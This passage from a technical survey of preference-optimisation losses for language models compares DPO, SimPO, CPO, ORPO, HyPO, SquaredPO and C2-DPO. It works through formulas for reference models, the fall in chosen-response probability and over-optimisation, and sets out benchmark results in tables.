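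SimPO's lead also depends on the data. When the team labelled Llama-3-Instruct's responses with a stronger reward model, SimPO and DPO had the same raw win rate, 47.5%, and SimPO led only after the win rates were corrected for length.

### CPO and ORPO add supervised training

Two other losses without a reference model include a supervised term for the chosen response. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) uses whole-response log-probabilities and a target of zero:

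L = −log σ( β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x) ) − λ log π(y_w|x).

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) first converts each response's average log-probability per token into a probability p, then compares odds:

L = −log p_w − λ log σ( log(p_w/(1 − p_w)) − log(p_l/(1 − p_l)) ).

Both supervised terms give the chosen response extra weight, which again lowers the effective f. For CPO with λ = 1 and β = 0.1, f is always below 0.1. For ORPO, if the two responses have equal length and p is 0.4 for both, differentiating gives an f of 0.29 when λ is 0.5 and 0.63 when λ is 2. All of these values would raise the chosen response's probability in the worked example, but only 0.63 would also widen the margin, which requires an f above about 0.39.

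Meng and colleagues report neither ranking accuracy nor the probability of chosen responses for CPO or ORPO, so this remains a prediction. They do report scores on generated answers, and the table compares those for AlpacaEval 2 with those for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Training | Mistral Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral Base, GSM8K | Llama-3 Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3 Instruct, GSM8K |
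|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 28.1% | 26.0% | 68.7% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 21.8% | 40.3% | 49.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 22.2% | 44.7% | 50.7% |
| CPO | 9.8% | 33.1% | 28.9% | 67.4% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 42.2% | 28.5% | 64.6% |

DPO and SimPO lost almost the same amount in mathematics, although only DPO has a reference model. CPO and ORPO, which both include a supervised term, kept or improved most of the mathematics scores but gained less in chat. The supervised term explains this pattern better than the reference model does. Adding such a term to SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct with the stronger labels raised the GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7% to 41.4%.

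### What can go wrong without an anchor

Removing the reference model changes which policy the loss treats as ideal. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that the plain loss with a target of zero corresponds to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which maximises

(average reward of the policy's responses) + β · (entropy of the policy).

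Entropy is the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own responses, and it is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. Replacing the reference model with an entropy term is therefore equivalent to using a reference that gives every possible response the same probability. Such a reference never gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. The optimal policy margin is the reward gap divided by β, so the optimal policy correctly ranks every pair in which the Bradley–Terry reward favours the chosen response. But the reference also gives a fluent answer and a random string of tokens the same probability, so the objective favours fluent text only if the reward does.

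Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, applied this result to SimPO, treating length normalisation and γ as practical additions. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on summaries of Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works well for DPO, every SimPO run over-optimised, meaning that training continued to optimise the objective after the summaries had stopped improving. The log-probabilities of the responses became extremely low, and a larger γ made this worse. SimPO did much better at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷.

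The exact threshold comes from one run per setting, on a weak model and an easy task, so it probably won't carry over. Meng and colleagues also found that the learning rate matters. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 26.0% to 53.7% but lowered the score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, from 78.5% to 57.4%. Halving the learning rate gave a win rate of 44.6% and a GSM8K score of 77.0%. On Gemma-2-9B, the mathematics score hardly changed at any of the learning rates they tried.

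The more severe failures in Çağatan and Akgün occurred in online training, where the policy generates new summaries and a separate reward model scores them. With a KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for all three model sizes. With an entropy bonus, the 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point, even at learning rates ten and twenty times lower. As a policy drifts from the reference model, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back, whereas the entropy bonus rewards it for making its responses less likely. The 1-billion-parameter model, however, trained stably at a low learning rate with or without the entropy bonus.

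That explanation doesn't transfer directly to DPO. If the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses fall equally, the DPO loss doesn't change, so the reference model doesn't counteract the fall, unlike the KL penalty in online training. Çağatan and Akgün themselves conclude that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent over-optimisation on fixed data.

They suggest that the reference model mainly supplies a small margin there, because its average margin over each batch stayed within a narrow range. But averaging over a batch removes most of the variation between pairs. If individual margins have a standard deviation of 47 nats, as Yang and colleagues measured for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average over 64 pairs has a standard deviation of only about 6 nats. A constant γ can replace that average but can't reproduce the differences between pairs.

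### How strong should the constraint be?

A developer can also keep the reference model but reduce its influence. Liu and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback with several values of β, then repeated the training with a target of zero. The table gives reward accuracy and whole-response ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, and the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score.

| Training | Reward accuracy | Ranking accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 |
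|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.5% | 7.57 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.03 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 13.29 |
| DPO, β = 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.06 |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.25 |
| DPO, β = 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.36 |
| No reference, β = 100 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 12.84 |

Ranking accuracy rose by 21 points as β fell from 0.1 to 0.005, while reward accuracy rose by only 5 points. This fits the formula for the optimal policy margin. Answer quality peaked at β = 0.01 and dropped at lower values. For Tulu 2, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, quality peaked at β = 0.02. At 0.005 the model degenerated, although its ranking accuracy had reached 68.0%.

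DPO with β at 0.005 and the loss without a reference model gave nearly the same results, with ranking accuracy around 70% and a score between 12 and 13. Weakening the constraint far enough therefore had much the same effect as removing it. Liu and colleagues found that DPO with a well-chosen β also beat ORPO, which scored 14.7 in a comparable setting. ORPO's earlier lead came from a comparison with DPO at β = 0.1.

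With the last row's very large β of 100 and a target of zero, a pair that the policy ranks correctly by only a tenth of a nat has a weight of 0.00005. Training therefore makes large updates on misranked pairs and almost stops once their order is right. Even so, the model's answers were about twice as long as those of the best DPO model. Liu and colleagues traced part of the extra length to the end-of-response token, which the reference-free loss made much less likely after both good and bad responses.

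The paper's token measurements suggest that the probability of the chosen responses as a whole fell, though it doesn't report that probability directly. DPO lowered token probabilities in general, and a small set of tokens changed far more than the rest. Among common tokens, the end-of-response token's probability fell the most, and it fell further as β shrank. The paper illustrates the scale with a difference of 10 nats, which would make a token 22,000 times less likely. A smaller β improved the ranking but made the largest probability changes larger still.

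### Does a stronger reference model help?

The reference model does not have to be the policy's starting point. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models as the reference, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which themselves score 20.55 and 34.40 on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives the best score for each combination.

| Policy | Before DPO | Its own starting point as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
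|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Each policy did best when the reference was a stronger model from its own family. Using the other family's model as the reference gave worse results than using the policy's own starting point, and left Tulu 2 with a lower score than it had before training. Liu and colleagues infer that the reference must be compatible with the policy, though two policies and two references are limited evidence for a general rule.

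With the suitable references, the best β was 1, which is 50 to 100 times larger than the best β when the reference was the policy's own starting point. The weight each pair has at the start of training may explain the difference. When the policy and reference are the same model, every pair starts with a weight of one half. Suppose instead that β is 1, the policy gives two responses equal probability, and the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability 10 nats higher than the rejected one. The weight then starts at almost 1. If the reference model gives the rejected response the higher log-probability by the same margin, the weight starts at almost 0. DPO with a strong reference and a large β may therefore train on the pairs whose labels match the stronger model's ranking and skip the others.

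In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters against seven reference models of up to 14 billion, first one at a time and then in weighted mixtures. They measured ranking accuracy directly, on a per-token basis. Six of the seven single references beat nearly every mixture, and it mattered little which of the six they used. They compare the reference model to the penalty in ridge regression, which keeps estimates from becoming extreme but contributes little information about the right answer.

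The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Liu and colleagues scored answers generated by 7-billion-parameter models, while Wu and Echarghaoui used a much smaller model, trained on 5,000 pairs, to rank written responses. But Wu and Echarghaoui's results give little reason to expect that a stronger reference model alone would improve the ranking.

### Updating the reference, or training it first

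Alexey Gorbatovski and colleagues introduced trust-region DPO (TR-DPO) in 2024. It updates the reference model during training so that it follows the policy. Each time the reference matches the policy, the reward margin returns to zero and each preference pair's weight returns to one half, so training can keep correcting an error that ordinary DPO would leave in place.

If three in four raters prefer the chosen response and β is 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy margin gives a correction of 11 nats for a full round of DPO. If each round ran to its optimum and the result became the next reference, five rounds would overcome an initial error of 50 nats. But updating the reference this way also removes the limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point. It could also prolong the fall in the chosen response's probability where coupling is strong, because each update renews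 the push on pairs whose margins have already grown.

*Pre-DPO* (2025) trains a "guiding" reference model on the preference data, then uses it as the reference in another DPO run. If the policy in the second run starts from the original model, each pair's initial weight depends on how much the first run changed its margin. At β = 0.1, a pair whose margin grew by 10 nats starts with a weight of 0.73, and one whose margin shrank by 10 nats starts with 0.27. The second run therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model was able to learn in the first.

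The *Pre-DPO* experiments tested whether the reference model acts by weighting preference pairs. They split the preference data into two halves and trained a guiding reference model on each. The policy scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 when its guiding model had been trained on the same half as the policy. This supports the weighting explanation, because a model can weight pairs more usefully when it has already learned from them. The scores don't measure whether the chosen responses became more or less likely.

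### Premature satisfaction

In their 2026 work on reference mismatch, Yuan and colleagues use the reference model only for pairs that it ranks correctly. They aim to prevent premature satisfaction, in which DPO's gradient weakens early on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

In their example, β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin is −1. The policy still makes the rejected response 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one. But it has gained 2 nats on the reference, so DPO's weight is σ(−2) = 0.119. Their method, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, clips the reference margin at zero:

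L = −log σ( β · (policy margin − max(0, reference margin)) ).

The target in the example is now 0, and the weight is σ(1) = 0.731, about six times as large as before. When a pair's reference margin is positive, HyPO is identical to DPO.

The effect was smaller in the controlled experiment than in this example, because β was only 0.01. At that value, the same margins give weights of 0.495 under DPO and 0.502 under HyPO. Real margins are often much larger, but the difference between the weights stays moderate. If the reference margin is −50 and the policy margin has reached −10, the weight is 0.40 under DPO and 0.52 under HyPO.

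Yuan and colleagues describe HyPO as keeping the reference's stabilising influence where the reference is right. The weights suggest that the reference instead strengthens the update on those pairs, because a positive reference margin raises the target. If the reference margin is +30 and the policy starts at the same margin, DPO and HyPO give the pair a weight of 0.5 at β = 0.01, while a loss without a reference would give it 0.43. HyPO gives every pair the larger of the two weights that DPO and the reference-free loss would assign, so it never restrains an update more than either of them does.

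A better reference wouldn't make the clipping unnecessary, because a reference trained with SimPO still has negative margins on about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs.

### How much does the clipping contribute?

The best-controlled comparison trains DPO and HyPO from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model, with the same data, learning rate and β. Final whole-response ranking accuracy on held-out pairs was 55.9% for DPO and 60.4% for HyPO. HyPO also increased the average policy margin faster and further on pairs that the reference model had misranked. On AlpacaEval 2 prompts, a judge preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's 55.9% of the time.

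HyPO's one-line change raised ranking accuracy by 4.5 points. Liu and colleagues gained more, about 10 points, on Mistral by halving β from 0.01 to 0.005, but their change made the answers worse, while HyPO's improved them. Yuan and colleagues report a single run, so chance may account for part of the difference.

The main benchmark results use a more elaborate version of HyPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2 and raw win rates for Arena-Hard.

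| Starting model | Benchmark | DPO | SimPO | TR-DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 22.6% | 27.3% | 24.9% | 32.8% |
| Mistral Base | Arena-Hard | 7.9% | 11.2% | 9.5% | 13.9% |
| Mistral Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 35.1% | 38.4% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| Mistral Instruct | Arena-Hard | 15.4% | 20.5% | 18.2% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3 Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 24.3% | 30.7% | 31.8% | 34.7% |
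| Llama-3 Base | Arena-Hard | 23.0% | 30.1% | 31.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama-3 Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.9% | 46.0% | 46.7% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3 Instruct | Arena-Hard | 31.5% | 32.1% | 32.5% | 35.2% |

HyPO came first in every row, and Yuan and colleagues calculate an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO. But this version of HyPO also uses a SimPO-trained model as its reference and adds 10 nats to every target. The paper's ablation on Llama-3 Base separates the effects of the three parts.

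| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| HyPO with clipping only | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Clipping and SimPO-trained reference | 33.2% | 32.5% |
| Clipping, SimPO-trained reference and 10-nat margin | 34.7% | 33.6% |

Of the 10.4 points gained on the length-controlled measure, clipping accounts for 4.5, the better reference for 4.4 and the extra margin for 1.5. On Llama-3 Instruct, removing the better reference from the full version lowered the length-controlled score by 4.2 points but the raw score by only 0.3.

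The ablation doesn't include ordinary DPO with the SimPO-trained reference, so it's unclear how much of that second gain depends on clipping. The full version also relies on an additional round of preference training, which produced its reference. DPO and SimPO in the main table were trained without this extra round, so the comparison with them is less even than it looks.

### Labels that the reference model is right to doubt

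Clipping relies on the label being right when the reference model disagrees with it. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold. If the label is wrong and the reference model correctly favours the other response, HyPO trains the model more strongly towards the wrong response than DPO would, and may amplify the label noise.

This concern seems substantial for a dataset like UltraFeedback, where human agreement is modest. The results with stronger references also support it. In Liu and colleagues' best runs, DPO at β = 1 would have given very little weight to pairs where a stronger model clearly disagreed with the label, whereas HyPO gives them extra weight. Both approaches improved the answers, so neither the label nor the reference can be trusted on every pair. A method that estimated which was more reliable for each pair might do better than both approaches, and Yuan and colleagues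 mention adaptive thresholds and learned gates as possible next steps.

### Which trade-off do these changes affect?

Nearly all the measured improvements are in ranking accuracy and its distance from the reference model. SimPO improves ranking per token, a smaller β improves it on whole responses, and HyPO moves some of the pairs that DPO leaves in the wrong order. These gains are expected, because each method either raises the target for misranked pairs or makes that target easier to reach.

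There is much less evidence on the chosen probability. Yuan and colleagues report ranking accuracy, margins and win rates for HyPO, but not the probability of the chosen responses. The one-step equations suggest that HyPO could lower this probability faster than DPO. In the worked example, a DPO step lowers the chosen log-probability by 0.35 per unit of weight. With the weights from Yuan and colleagues' example, the fall would be 0.04 under DPO and 0.26 under HyPO. When the two gradients for a pair overlap strongly, correcting the ranking faster also lowers the chosen response's probability faster.

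SimPO most directly tests whether the reference term causes the trade-off between accuracy and the probability of chosen responses. Its loss has no reference term, yet a larger γ still raised accuracy but lowered the likelihood of the chosen responses, and that likelihood fell drastically in the Pythia runs. The reference model therefore can't be the root cause. CPO and ORPO are the only losses in this comparison built to counter the fall, and they do so with a supervised term that could also be added to a loss that uses a reference model.

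## Must the chosen probability fall at the optimum?

Gradient coupling explains why a training step can lower the chosen response's probability, with or without a reference model. A deeper cause may also be that the policy that scores best on the objective gives the chosen response less probability than it had before training. Better optimisation would then make the fall larger. To examine this, we can ignore the model's parameters and suppose that training could give the responses any probabilities that add up to one.

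### A wider margin leaves room for the chosen response to gain

Write S for the total reference probability of the two responses in a pair, m for the policy margin and m_ref for the reference margin. Now keep the pair's total at S and leave every other response at its reference probability. The chosen response's probability is then

π(y_w|x) = S · σ(m), compared with π_ref(y_w|x) = S · σ(m_ref).

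Since σ is an increasing function, any policy margin above the reference margin raises the chosen response's probability. A policy can therefore reach any reward margin and rank the pair correctly without lowering that probability. Policies Q and R in the three-response example both do this.

The chosen response may gain little if probability moves only within the pair. If the reference model gives both responses the same probability and the margin widens by 10 nats, the chosen response gains 0.69 nats and the rejected one loses 9.31. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *C2-DPO* that the chosen response can gain at most the rejected response's reference probability, which is almost nothing when the reference model already favours the chosen response by 50 nats. A larger gain has to come from responses outside the pair, which can easily supply it because a single response of several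 hundred tokens has a negligible share of the total probability.

Instead of keeping the pair's total probability constant, the policy with the lowest KL(π ‖ π_ref) at a given margin m takes a little probability from the pair and spreads it over all other responses. The log-probability of the chosen response still rises by at least σ(−m) · (m − m_ref) nats. A penalty for moving away from the reference model therefore does not by itself explain a fall in the chosen response's probability.

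The DPO loss still allows the chosen probability to fall, because it does not change when the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses shift by the same amount. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this "likelihood underdetermination". They suggest that the shift tends to be downwards because a fine-tuned model gives both responses far more probability than it gives to meaningless text, so ordinary forgetting during training lowers both, and the loss gives no incentive to raise them again once the margin is wide enough.

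A policy with a lower DPO loss doesn't necessarily write better answers or stay closer to the reference model. Zhang and Ranganath construct a case with three responses in which one policy has a loss of 0.59 and another has a loss of 0.64. The policy with the lower loss has a slightly lower win rate against the reference model, 0.69 compared with 0.70, and is further from it.

### When does the KL-penalised optimum lower the chosen response?

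RLHF's objective does determine every probability, because it has a reward for each response and a penalty that covers all of them. Taking logarithms of its closed-form solution gives

log π_r(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x) = ( r(x, y_w) − β log Z(x) ) / β.

The chosen response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), so having a higher reward than the rejected response is not enough. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's own responses, which makes β log Z(x) a kind of average reward that gives extra weight to high-reward responses. It is close to the ordinary average when β is large and approaches the reward of the best response the reference model can produce as β shrinks.

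Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If two responses differed by one standard deviation, annotators would then prefer the better one 73% of the time. The value of β log Z(x) would be 1/(2β) above the average reward. The table shows how many responses have rewards above that threshold. The last column is for pairs drawn from the reference model in which the better response is always labelled as preferred.

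| β | Threshold above average | Share of all responses that gain | Share of chosen responses that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 48% | 73% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.00003% | 0.00006% |

At β = 0.1, almost every chosen response loses probability at the exact optimum, by 44 nats on average. The normal distribution exaggerates this loss because its upper tail contains much better responses than a real model would write. If the best available reward were 2 above the average, the threshold for gaining probability could not be higher than 2. But the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the normal distribution, because a weak penalty lets the optimal policy concentrate on the few best responses, and a chosen response that beat only one competitor is usually not among them.

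Such a fall isn't a defect of the objective, because the lost probability goes to responses with higher rewards. Whether those responses are better depends on whether the reward is accurate for responses outside the preference data. We can't determine this from DPO's data, because we can't infer the threshold from a label on one pair.

### When the average has to fall

There is a case in which no objective can prevent a fall. Take the change in log-probability and average it over responses drawn from the reference model:

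average of [ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π).

If the chosen responses follow the same distribution as the reference model's own output, the average change in their log-probability from the reference model to the policy is −KL(reference ‖ policy). The RLHF penalty uses the two models in the opposite order. Since the divergence is positive whenever the models differ, any change to the policy from the reference model lowers the chosen responses' average log-probability, whichever loss produced the change.

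Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, used this identity to argue that likelihoods should decrease under DPO. The model is usually fine-tuned on the chosen responses first, which brings the reference model's output close to their distribution. Their experiments with Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries were consistent with the argument. After fine-tuning on the chosen summaries, DPO lowered the rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries while the margin between them grew. Without the fine-tuning, the average reward showed little trend and the chosen summaries' rewards stayed above zero.

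For chosen responses with some other distribution q, the average change is

KL(q ‖ π_ref) − KL(q ‖ π).

The average log-probability of chosen responses rises if training brings the policy closer to q, the distribution of those responses, than the reference model was. Fine-tuning on chosen responses before DPO removes most of the room for improvement, but seldom all of it, so the average is certain to fall only if the reference model already matches q exactly.

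The condition clearly fails when another model wrote the responses. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) note in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that responses often come from another model. In UltraFeedback, for example, they come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. If the reference model has not been trained on such responses, their probability may have plenty of room to rise.

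The condition can also fail for the training responses. A dataset contains only a few responses to each prompt, and a flexible enough model could memorise them and raise all their probabilities by lowering those of other responses. The identity limits how the probabilities of new responses from the same source can change, so a rise on the training set doesn't contradict it.

Selecting the better of two responses from the reference model breaks the condition only slightly. Let p(y) be the chance that response y beats a random response from the reference model. The chosen responses have the distribution q(y) = 2 · p(y) · π_ref(y|x). Their divergence from the reference model is largest when annotators always agree on a single order, where it is log 2 − 1/2, or 0.19 nats. No objective can therefore raise the average log-probability of new chosen responses by more than 0.19 nats, counted over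 the whole response. A policy that moves much further from the reference model than q does will lower that average. The Baichuan2 experiments on mathematics fit this limit, since the chosen answers lost probability only when the larger Baichuan2 model had written both answers.

The identity fixes the direction of the average change, but the change can be tiny. Suppose the reference model matches the distribution of chosen responses, and 1% of its output is the kind that annotators reject. A policy that makes those responses 10 nats less likely, and spreads the freed probability evenly over the rest, widens the margin by about 10 nats. The average log-probability falls by 0.09 nats, and 99% of responses become slightly more likely. Real runs often lower the log-probability of chosen responses far more, and the identity doesn't explain why. For example, the fourfold difference in per-token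 probability between plain DPO and DPO-Shift at f = 0.95 adds up to nearly 300 nats over 200 tokens.

### A penalty on the pair alone gives the same loss

Pipano and colleagues look for the explanation in the penalty. They replace the KL divergence in RLHF with a more general f-divergence,

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over all responses of π_ref(y|x) · f( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where f is a function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(t) = t log t gives back the KL divergence. Write ρ_w and ρ_l for the ratios π/π_ref of the chosen and rejected responses, and f′ for the derivative of f. The same derivation that produced DPO then yields the f-DPO loss:

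L = −log σ( β f′(ρ_w) − β f′(ρ_l) ).

For t log t, the derivative is log t + 1. The ones cancel, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss.

To see where this loss comes from, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from the chosen response to the rejected one. At an optimum, such a move can't improve the objective in either direction. It affects only the two responses' own rewards and penalties, so the optimum must satisfy

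r(x, y_w) − β f′(ρ_w) = r(x, y_l) − β f′(ρ_l).

Rearranging this equation gives the reward difference used in the loss. This difference does not depend on the penalties on responses other than the two sampled ones. An objective that penalised changes only to the probabilities of those two responses would lead to the same loss.

That restricted objective has strange optimal policies. For t between 0 and 1, t log t is negative, so making a sampled response less likely than under the reference policy reduces the penalty. In the full KL penalty, the terms for the responses that gain this probability at least cancel the reduction. The restricted penalty has no terms for unsampled responses, so nothing cancels the reduction when the probability moves to them. The reduction is largest at t = 1/e, or about 0.368. Asadi and colleagues had already proved for DPO that if some unsampled response has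 a reward at least as high as a sampled one, the optimal policy cuts the sampled response to at most 0.368 of its reference probability. Pipano and colleagues extend this to every suitable f, replacing 0.368 with the point where f is smallest. The assumption about rewards is mild, because almost every possible response is unsampled.

The fall can be much larger than that. With the KL penalty, the optimal ratio is

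ρ = exp( −1 + (r − r_max) / β ),

where r is the response's reward and r_max is the best reward among unsampled responses. At β = 0.1, a chosen response whose reward is 0.5 below r_max ends at 0.0025 of its reference probability. Every unsampled response with a reward below r_max ends at zero.

These results don't prove that DPO training moves toward such a policy, since ordinary RLHF gives the same loss and has a different optimum. The optimum of ordinary RLHF also lowers the probability of any chosen response whose reward is below β log Z(x), so Asadi and colleagues go too far when they infer that ordinary RLHF is not susceptible to the problem. The restricted objective adds a second reason for the probability to fall, which applies even to responses with the highest reward.

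### Moving the minimum of f

Pipano and colleagues therefore propose a "displacement-resistant" function f, whose minimum is at t = 1 or above, so that the restricted objective does not reward making a sampled response less likely. For f to be usable, its derivative must also go to minus infinity as t approaches 0, provided the derivative has a limit there. Otherwise the optimal policy may give some responses zero probability, and the substitution used to derive the loss fails. They prove that f need not be convex, although earlier work had assumed it must be.

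Setting the derivative to zero gives the minimum for each of three losses. Audrey Huang and colleagues introduced χPO in 2024, and SquaredPO is the new proposal.

| Loss | f(t) | f′(t) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | t log t | log t + 1 | t = 1/e ≈ 0.368 |
| χPO | ½(t − 1)² + t log t | t + log t | t ≈ 0.567 |
| SquaredPO | ½(log t)² | (log t)/t | t = 1 |

By this rule, DPO should be the most likely to lower the probability of chosen responses and SquaredPO the least. Pipano and colleagues describe the condition as necessary but say they have not shown that it is sufficient.

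Even as a necessary condition, it has the weakness that whether a loss meets it depends on how one writes the penalty. Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f moves the minimum but changes neither the full divergence, because probabilities add up to one, nor the loss, because the constant in f′ cancels. For example, t log t − t + 1 gives the same KL divergence and the same DPO loss as t log t, but its minimum is at 1, so DPO meets the condition with one function and fails it with the other. Likewise, adding t − 1 to SquaredPO's function moves its minimum to 0.567 without changing SquaredPO's loss. The condition describes one restricted objective behind a loss, so it can't explain why two losses behave differently in training.

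The explanation must come from the losses. SquaredPO replaces DPO's reward β log ρ with β (log ρ)/ρ, which Pipano and colleagues interpret as DPO with an adaptive constant β/ρ. When a response becomes less likely, β/ρ grows, which they expect to counteract the fall in probability.

The adaptive constant has this effect when the chosen response's probability has fallen further than the rejected one's, because training then pushes much harder to raise the chosen probability. It has the opposite effect when the rejected probability has fallen further. Suppose the chosen log-probability is 1 nat below its starting value and the rejected one is 2 nats below. SquaredPO's reward margin is then about 12β. If both drop by another nat, the margin rises to 45β, which lowers the loss. The same drop would not change DPO's loss.

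SquaredPO also limits how much the chosen response's probability can rise. Because (log t)/t peaks at t = e, making the chosen response more than 2.7 times as likely as before increases the loss. A large reward margin must therefore come almost entirely from making the rejected response less likely.

A more plausible source of protection is that SquaredPO requires much smaller changes in log-probability. Suppose the chosen response keeps its probability while the rejected one becomes less likely. To reach a reward margin of 3 at β = 0.01, DPO has to lower the rejected response's log-probability by 300 nats, whereas SquaredPO has to lower it by only about 4.3. DPO would need a β of roughly 0.7 to reach the same margin with a 4.3-nat reduction.

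### What happened in training

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs with each loss, using β = 0.01 throughout. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. They then used GPT-4 to compare each trained model's summaries with those of the starting model on 512 held-out posts. The table gives the win rates.

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
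|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 ± 0.7% | 51.2 ± 0.8% | 51.8 ± 1.0% |
| 2 | 50.6 ± 1.1% | 48.9 ± 1.1% | 45.0 ± 1.1% |
| 4 | 51.0 ± 0.7% | 48.3 ± 1.1% | 34.7 ± 1.3% |

After one epoch, DPO was slightly ahead of SquaredPO, but not significantly so in statistical terms. After four epochs, DPO's summaries won only about a third of the comparisons, while SquaredPO's won 51.0%. SquaredPO was clearly better at avoiding damage, but a 51% win rate means that the model had barely improved on its starting point. After one epoch on the summaries, the two losses also gave nearly the same scores on general benchmarks. SquaredPO scored 29.2% and DPO 29.6% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and they scored 7.92 and 7.93 on MT-Bench.

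The chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. In a second experiment, which trained a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.57% for DPO and 1.64% for SquaredPO, so the steady decline under DPO is not universal.

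These falls did not follow from the identity for the average change. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had not been fine-tuned on the Reddit summaries, and it could not have written them, because the dataset is older than the model. The probability of the preferred summaries could therefore have risen.

The experiment can't show how much the shape of f contributed. With the same β, SquaredPO reaches a given reward margin after the policy has moved far less, so a fair comparison would use a much larger β for DPO. The settings were standard for DPO and were not tuned for SquaredPO, which may have hurt its results in the first epoch. The evaluation covered win rates, benchmarks and chosen probabilities, but not reward accuracy or ranking accuracy. It therefore shows that a different loss can reduce the fall in chosen probability, but leaves the effect on accuracy unmeasured.

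### Constraining the pair

Asadi and colleagues take a more direct approach. Their method, C2-DPO, keeps DPO's loss and adds a constraint on the pair:

φ(π(y_w|x)) + φ(π(y_l|x)) = φ(π_ref(y_w|x)) + φ(π_ref(y_l|x)),

where φ is any function that always increases. The right-hand side never changes during training, so if one response gains, the other must lose. When the reward margin is positive, the chosen response has gained relative to the rejected one, so it must be the one that rises.

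With φ(t) = t, this is the constant-total construction. With φ(t) = log t, the chosen log-probability must rise by exactly as much as the rejected one falls, so widening the margin by 10 nats raises the chosen log-probability by 5 nats. The logarithmic version therefore protects the chosen response more strongly when the reference model already favours it, because the constant total then allows its probability to rise hardly at all.

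The guarantee holds for one isolated pair. Suppose annotators compare every pair among three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt. If A gains probability, B and C must both lose it, but the constraint on B and C requires one to gain when the other loses. Only a policy that leaves all three probabilities unchanged satisfies every constraint. The logarithmic version has a related problem when both responses come from the reference model. It keeps the average change in log-probability at zero, and by the identity above, only the reference model has an average change of zero.

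In practice, C2-DPO avoids this contradiction by using a penalty in place of a strict constraint. The logarithmic version adds

λ · ( log ρ_w + log ρ_l )²

to the DPO loss, or uses the absolute value instead of the square. The main experiments set λ to 0.0002. If both responses fall by 50 nats, the squared penalty is 2, nearly three times the DPO loss at the start of training. But the penalty is just as large when the rejected response falls by 100 nats and the chosen one stays where it was. It therefore also acts on pairs in which nothing has gone wrong, and it no longer guarantees that the chosen response rises.

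Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback with both choices of φ and both forms of penalty. With Claude as judge, all four versions beat DPO in tests on 200 prompts, and the logarithmic versions did best. The logarithmic version also beat DPO on a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Restoring the penalty on other responses

Guo and colleagues return to the part of the objective that DPO leaves out. The derivative of DPO's loss with respect to the reward margin M splits into two terms:

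−σ(−M) = −1/2 + ( σ(M) − 1/2 ).

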